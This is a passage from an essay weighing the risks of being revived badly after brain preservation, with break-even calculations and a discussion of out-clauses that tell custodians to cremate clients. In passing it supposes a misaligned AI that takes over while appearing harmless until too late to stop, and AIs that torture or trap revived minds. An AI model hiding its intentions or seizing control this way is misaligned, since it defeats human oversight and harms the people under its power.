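### Indifference, hostility and error

A bad revival requires someone to go to the trouble of reviving a preserved person. This makes many of the horror stories less plausible, because their villains could get what they want more easily from someone else.

Indifferent revivers would want to use the person for something. One participant in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines scans of preserved brains that anyone can download. Children run them while learning to program, hobbyists test poker software on them, and search companies make them read every page on the internet. In *recreational cryonics*, topynate similarly worries about strangers running a person's brain-state on a whim. A reply there compares such fears to those of a child about to start school. Some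 children suffer bullying and humiliation, but most grow up to be functional adults. The comparison is less reassuring because no one has ever been revived from cryonic storage, so there are no outcomes to compare with those of schoolchildren.

On forced labour, another participant in the discussion asked why anyone would use unwilling human minds if they could make new ones that didn't object. Emulated workers would be most tempting in a world that could run scanned brains but couldn't yet build capable AI. Capable AI seems to be coming first, since ordinary software already reads web pages and plays poker, but nobody can emulate a human brain.

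Research is a better motive for reviving people, though after an early takeover an AI could study the living instead. After two centuries without a cure for ageing, the preserved might be the only people left who remember the 2020s. Story's scenario of being revived as a research subject is therefore much more plausible after a long wait than a short one. Research into revival itself is the exception because it needs preserved brains whenever it happens, and one participant pointed out that "someone has to be the first attempted revival."

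A hostile AI or ruler would usually have even less need for preserved people. A sadist in control of a superintelligence could torture the living or create new victims. The most specific fear in the discussion is of an AI or a civilisation that builds a real hell to punish past wrongs, such as eating meat or giving too little to charity. Punishment requires the people who did wrong, and after a long wait only those in storage would be available. But a society would have to hate them enough to repair them rather than let them thaw.

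A hostile AI is also one possible source of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. A few hundred preserved people would add little to such a catastrophe, since an AI that caused one could create any number of minds. But cryonics could add a particular person to the victims. The small number of people in storage would not protect them, because an AI could copy a single scan many times.

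One participant was more worried about an AI whose makers tried to make it friendly and only partly succeeded. It would care what happens to people, but in ways they wouldn't choose. An AI that valued human life above all else might revive everyone it could and then forbid them to die. This danger is more plausible than sadism because the AI would have a reason to revive people, which an indifferent AI rarely would. Partial concern could also produce the comfortable powerlessness that Nesov expects, so it is hard to say what share of revivals in scenario C would leave people trapped.

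Only preserved people are at risk from well-meant error, since only they go through revival. It can also happen in scenario A. A LessWrong thread called *Survey* asked for the most negative plausible stories in which cryonics works. In one, an early and imperfect revival leaves a person unable to speak, in constant pain, and with an almost unlimited lifespan. Doctors eventually repair the brain but can't restore the memories. A commenter thought this was not much worse than death, since the repaired person could still choose to die, but the commenter overlooked the years of pain before the repair.

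Careful testing should prevent most such errors. According to *Revival of Alcor Patients*, revivers will have to test any method on human subjects before using it on the preserved and, for ethical reasons, will have to rely heavily on simulations and emulations. If the emulations are conscious, they would suffer in place of the human subjects when a test goes wrong. Chomanski reports a related concern among philosophers that researchers might never notice an artificial mind's suffering, because they might not be able to tell when it is conscious or what it feels. A kind superintelligence would probably notice, and would then repair the mind or let it die. Errors should therefore be rarer and shorter in scenario A than in scenario D, where well-meaning but much less skilled people attempt the first revivals.

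### How bad a bad revival would have to be

Suppose that a good revival is better than staying dead by some amount G, and that a bad revival is worse than staying dead by b times as much. Before its price, preservation is worth

P(good) × G − P(bad) × b × G

The benefit disappears when b reaches P(good) ÷ P(bad), which is the break-even factor.

If every revival in scenario C is bad and every revival in A and D is good, the illustration's invented numbers give a 12.2 per cent chance of a good revival and a 0.34 per cent chance of a bad one. A bad revival would then have to be about 36 times as bad as a good one is good to cancel the benefit.

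A pessimist might give A a probability of 0.10, B 0.50, C 0.30 and D 0.10, and put willingness to revive people in C at 0.3 instead of 0.1. The chance of a good revival then falls to 3.2 per cent, the chance of a bad one rises to 2.0 per cent, and the break-even factor drops to about 1.6.

| Assumptions | Good revival | Bad revival | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 12.2% | 0.34% | 36 |
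| Half the revivals in C are good | 12.4% | 0.17% | 74 |
| Willingness in C is 0.5 | 12.2% | 1.69% | 7.3 |
| 5% of revivals in A and D go badly wrong | 11.6% | 0.95% | 12 |
| Pessimist's scenarios, willingness in C is 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.68% | 4.7 |
| Pessimist's scenarios, willingness in C is 0.3 | 3.2% | 2.03% | 1.6 |

About 2 in 5 revived people would wake in scenario C under the pessimist's numbers, but only 1 in 37 would under the illustration's. Many people might accept the 1 in 37 risk for a very long and happy life. Few would accept the 2 in 5 risk if waking in C meant agony, since most would probably consider prolonged agony more than 1.6 times as bad as a good life is good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would refuse both.

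The factor depends on how revivals divide between good futures and bad ones. It doesn't depend on q, the chance that the brain still holds enough information, because q multiplies both probabilities. Two people who disagree about how well cryonics preserves brains should still agree on the factor if they agree about AI and the vault. The probability of extinction affects the factor only by leaving less room for the other scenarios.

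Errors in good futures matter even if they are rare, because the illustration has far more revivals in those futures. If 2.8 per cent of revivals in scenarios A and D ended in traps, those two scenarios would produce as many bad outcomes as all of scenario C. A person worried about traps should therefore care about both misaligned AI and how carefully friendly people would test their methods.

Treating every revival in C as bad is a harsh assumption, and for some people the result depends almost entirely on it. On Nesov's odds, with willingness in C at 0.1, about three quarters of revivals happen in C. If all of those were bad, the break-even factor would be 0.3, and preservation would be a mistake even if a bad revival were only half as bad as a good one is good. But Nesov expects humans in that future to live well, so on his view most of these revivals would count as good.

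A factor of 36 might not be enough for a case like Story's virtual world, whose 500,000 years are about 360 times as long as the 1,400-year life in Bostrom's model. If each year of tedium were as bad as a year of the good life is good, and one in ten revivals in C were like this while the rest were no better or worse than death, the harm would roughly cancel the benefit in the base case. However, a pleasant virtual world could run just as fast, and 500,000 good years would raise the value of a good revival just as much. Extreme durations therefore count against preservation only if bad revivals are more likely than good ones to have them.

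The price of preservation makes all of this less favourable. If it equals the value of a 1 in 33 chance of a good revival, which was Kaufman's break-even point, the factor falls from 36 to 27 in the base case and from 1.6 to less than 0.1 in the pessimist's case. The pessimist's factor falls so far because a 3.2 per cent chance of a good revival is worth barely more than the price.

### Medicine, children and the living

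Cryonicists have long replied that if this worry were a good reason to reject revival, it would also be a reason to reject things that everyone accepts. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* quotes a 1967 version by Henderson and Ettinger, who asked what parent would hesitate to save a child "merely because the child *might* later be unhappy". McKenzie argues more broadly that the possibility of a malevolent AI is mostly a general argument against medicine, life extension and having children.

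A heart operation that lets someone live to see the AI transition exposes them to whatever follows, much as preservation does. But the patient, unlike a preserved person, also gets the years before the transition, which are almost certain to be free of AI torture. The patient can also watch events and may still be able to choose death if things look bad enough.

How much ten extra years of ordinary life matter depends on what a person hopes to gain. They are less than 1 per cent of a 1,400-year life, so someone who signs up for cryonics to live for centuries can't consistently treat them as decisive, though someone who mainly wants to see their grandchildren grow up can.

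Having children is a weaker comparison because parents impose the risk on someone who can't consent, whereas cryonicists accept it for themselves. It also won't persuade anyone who agrees that the risk is a reason not to have children. The reply therefore works best against people who would accept any operation that might prolong their lives but reject cryonics for fear of AI, because they need to explain why they treat the two differently.

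Another reply is that an AI able to upload and torture the dead could do the same to the living, so there is no reason to single out preservation. The AI could do both, but someone who will die before superintelligence arrives can avoid that fate completely by choosing cremation, while someone who will still be alive can't avoid it by refusing to sign up for cryonics.

The reply does show that little is at stake for the young. With the illustration's numbers and superintelligence in 2030, signing up adds at most about 0.003 percentage points to a 30-year-old's chance of a bad revival and about 0.17 points to a 90-year-old's. The chance of a good revival rises in the same proportion, by about 0.12 and 6.1 points, so the factor of 36 applies at both ages. Being likely to live until the transition makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better.

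A stranger reply is that if a superintelligence could rebuild people who were never preserved, then refusing preservation and asking not to be revived would make any revival more likely to be hostile. An AI that respected the request would leave the person dead, so only one that ignored it would revive them.

Signing up for cryonics may lower the share of revivals that are bad, but that is a poor reason to sign up, because it can also raise the number of bad revivals. In a million futures that matched the illustration, a preserved person would be revived in about 126,000, and about 3,400 of those revivals would be bad. Suppose that someone who refused preservation would be revived in ten futures, all of them bad. Refusing would then raise the share of bad revivals from under 3 per cent to 100 per cent, but reduce their number from about 3,400 to ten.

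The argument also assumes that an AI could bring back someone whose brain no longer exists, which is doubtful if a mind rebuilt from records only resembles the original person. Reasoning about shares of surviving selves can also count against cryonics. One participant in the LessWrong discussion refused it, arguing that signing up would place more of their surviving selves in worlds where few other people survive.

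### Instructions to end preservation

McKenzie opened the LessWrong discussion by proposing an out-clause, an instruction to end one's preservation if stated conditions occur. The examples were an imminent unfriendly AI and a malevolent dictator whose army is about to take over the world. McKenzie presented the clause as a way to reduce the risk of being revived into such a future and acknowledged that nothing could eliminate that risk.

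Under the proposal, the present custodians would act before the worst revivers get hold of the vault. Several people objected that such revivers wouldn't care about anyone's instructions, but the proposal doesn't rely on them to follow any. A clause that merely forbids revival in a bad future would protect people only from revivers who respect their wishes.

In *Less Dead*, a March 2026 announcement, Nectome says it will similarly ask each client what to do if it is about to lose custody of their body, for example because of a major change of government. Clients can choose cremation or ask to stay preserved even though Nectome would no longer control what happens to them. Nectome had not yet preserved its first client when it made the announcement, so nobody has tested these arrangements.

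An out-clause matters more for Nectome's clients than for people in liquid nitrogen. Bodies in liquid nitrogen thaw if the regular refills stop, which is a grave weakness in most futures but a crude out-clause after a takeover. Chemically fixed bodies lack this out-clause. If fixation raised the chance of staying in storage from 0.5 to 0.9 in scenario C and from 0.4 to 0.8 in D, the chance of a good revival would rise from 12.2 to 13.1 per cent and the chance of a bad one from 0.34 to 0.61 per cent. The break-even factor would fall from 36 to 22.

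With either kind of storage, the organisation's own staff would probably have to watch for the trigger. Loss of custody is a fairly good trigger because the staff would know about it. "Unfriendly AI is imminent" is a much worse one, since AI researchers already disagree about whether it is. Participants in the discussion worried that an organisation might misread its instructions, and that vague wording would invite corruption. An organisation short of money might be tempted to decide that the conditions had been met, because it would then have one fewer person to store.

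The organisation might also be unable or unwilling to act. Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions*, a member's requests don't bind Alcor unless an authorised officer accepts them in a signed document, so a letter placed in the member's file wouldn't be enough. Carrying out an out-clause might also become a crime if courts came to regard preserved people as living patients.

A fast takeover may leave staff no time to cremate patients who have out-clauses. A misaligned AI trying to take over would behave well until it was too late to stop it, so staff would have no reason to act before then. Even a few days' warning might not be enough. If each cremation took two hours and all 252 people in Alcor's care had out-clauses, one cremator running day and night would need three weeks. Out-clauses are better suited to slower dangers, such as an advancing army or a government gradually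 seizing control of AI.

False alarms are the main cost, because a cremated person can't benefit if the danger passes. Let d be the chance that the clause takes effect in time in scenario C, and f the chance that it takes effect by mistake in A or D. Adding the clause to a preservation is worthwhile if

b > 36 × f ÷ d

where 36 is the break-even factor from the illustration. If the clause works half the time in C and misfires 10 per cent of the time in good futures, it helps anyone who thinks a bad revival is more than about 7 times as bad as a good one is good.

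If the clause is just as likely to misfire as to work, the threshold is 36 again, and the clause helps only people who would be better off not signing up. An out-clause therefore has to distinguish good futures from bad ones, which the AI transition could make unusually difficult. An aligned superintelligence might transform the world fast enough to frighten the staff into acting, while a misaligned one might deliberately appear harmless. A long wait also makes false alarms more likely. A 1 per cent chance of one each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century.

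For the pessimist, whose factor is 1.6, even a mediocre clause is worth having. A clause that misfired three times as often as it worked would still help anyone who thought a bad revival was more than about 5 times as bad as a good one is good. But because the factor is so low, most people who share the pessimist's beliefs and fear a bad revival that much would do better to choose cremation from the start.

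Story's point about transformative experience also applies to out-clauses. Someone writing one in 2026 has to decide which futures would be unbearable without having lived in any of them. One participant in the discussion gave the silly example of a future where there is a nuclear war but everybody is telekinetic, and asked how anyone could leave sensible instructions for it. A person whose clause mentioned only the war would be cremated, regardless of what else that future offered.

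Another participant advised people to choose deferment instead of death and wait in storage until conditions improve. Nectome's clients can do this to some extent by restricting how revivers may bring them back. They might rule out emulation that destroys the brain, allow it only after a hundred years if nothing else has worked, or wait until 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. These restrictions offer little protection in scenario C, because revivers could ignore them. They are well suited to preventing well-meant mistakes, because careful revivers would follow them and learn from earlier patients.

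Waiting keeps the chance of a good revival open, but the vault could be lost in the meantime. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing the vault, an extra hundred years would reduce a person's chance of still being preserved by almost two thirds. An aligned superintelligence could probably keep a vault much safer than that, so waiting would be least risky in scenario A and most risky in scenario D, where the revivers are also most likely to make mistakes.
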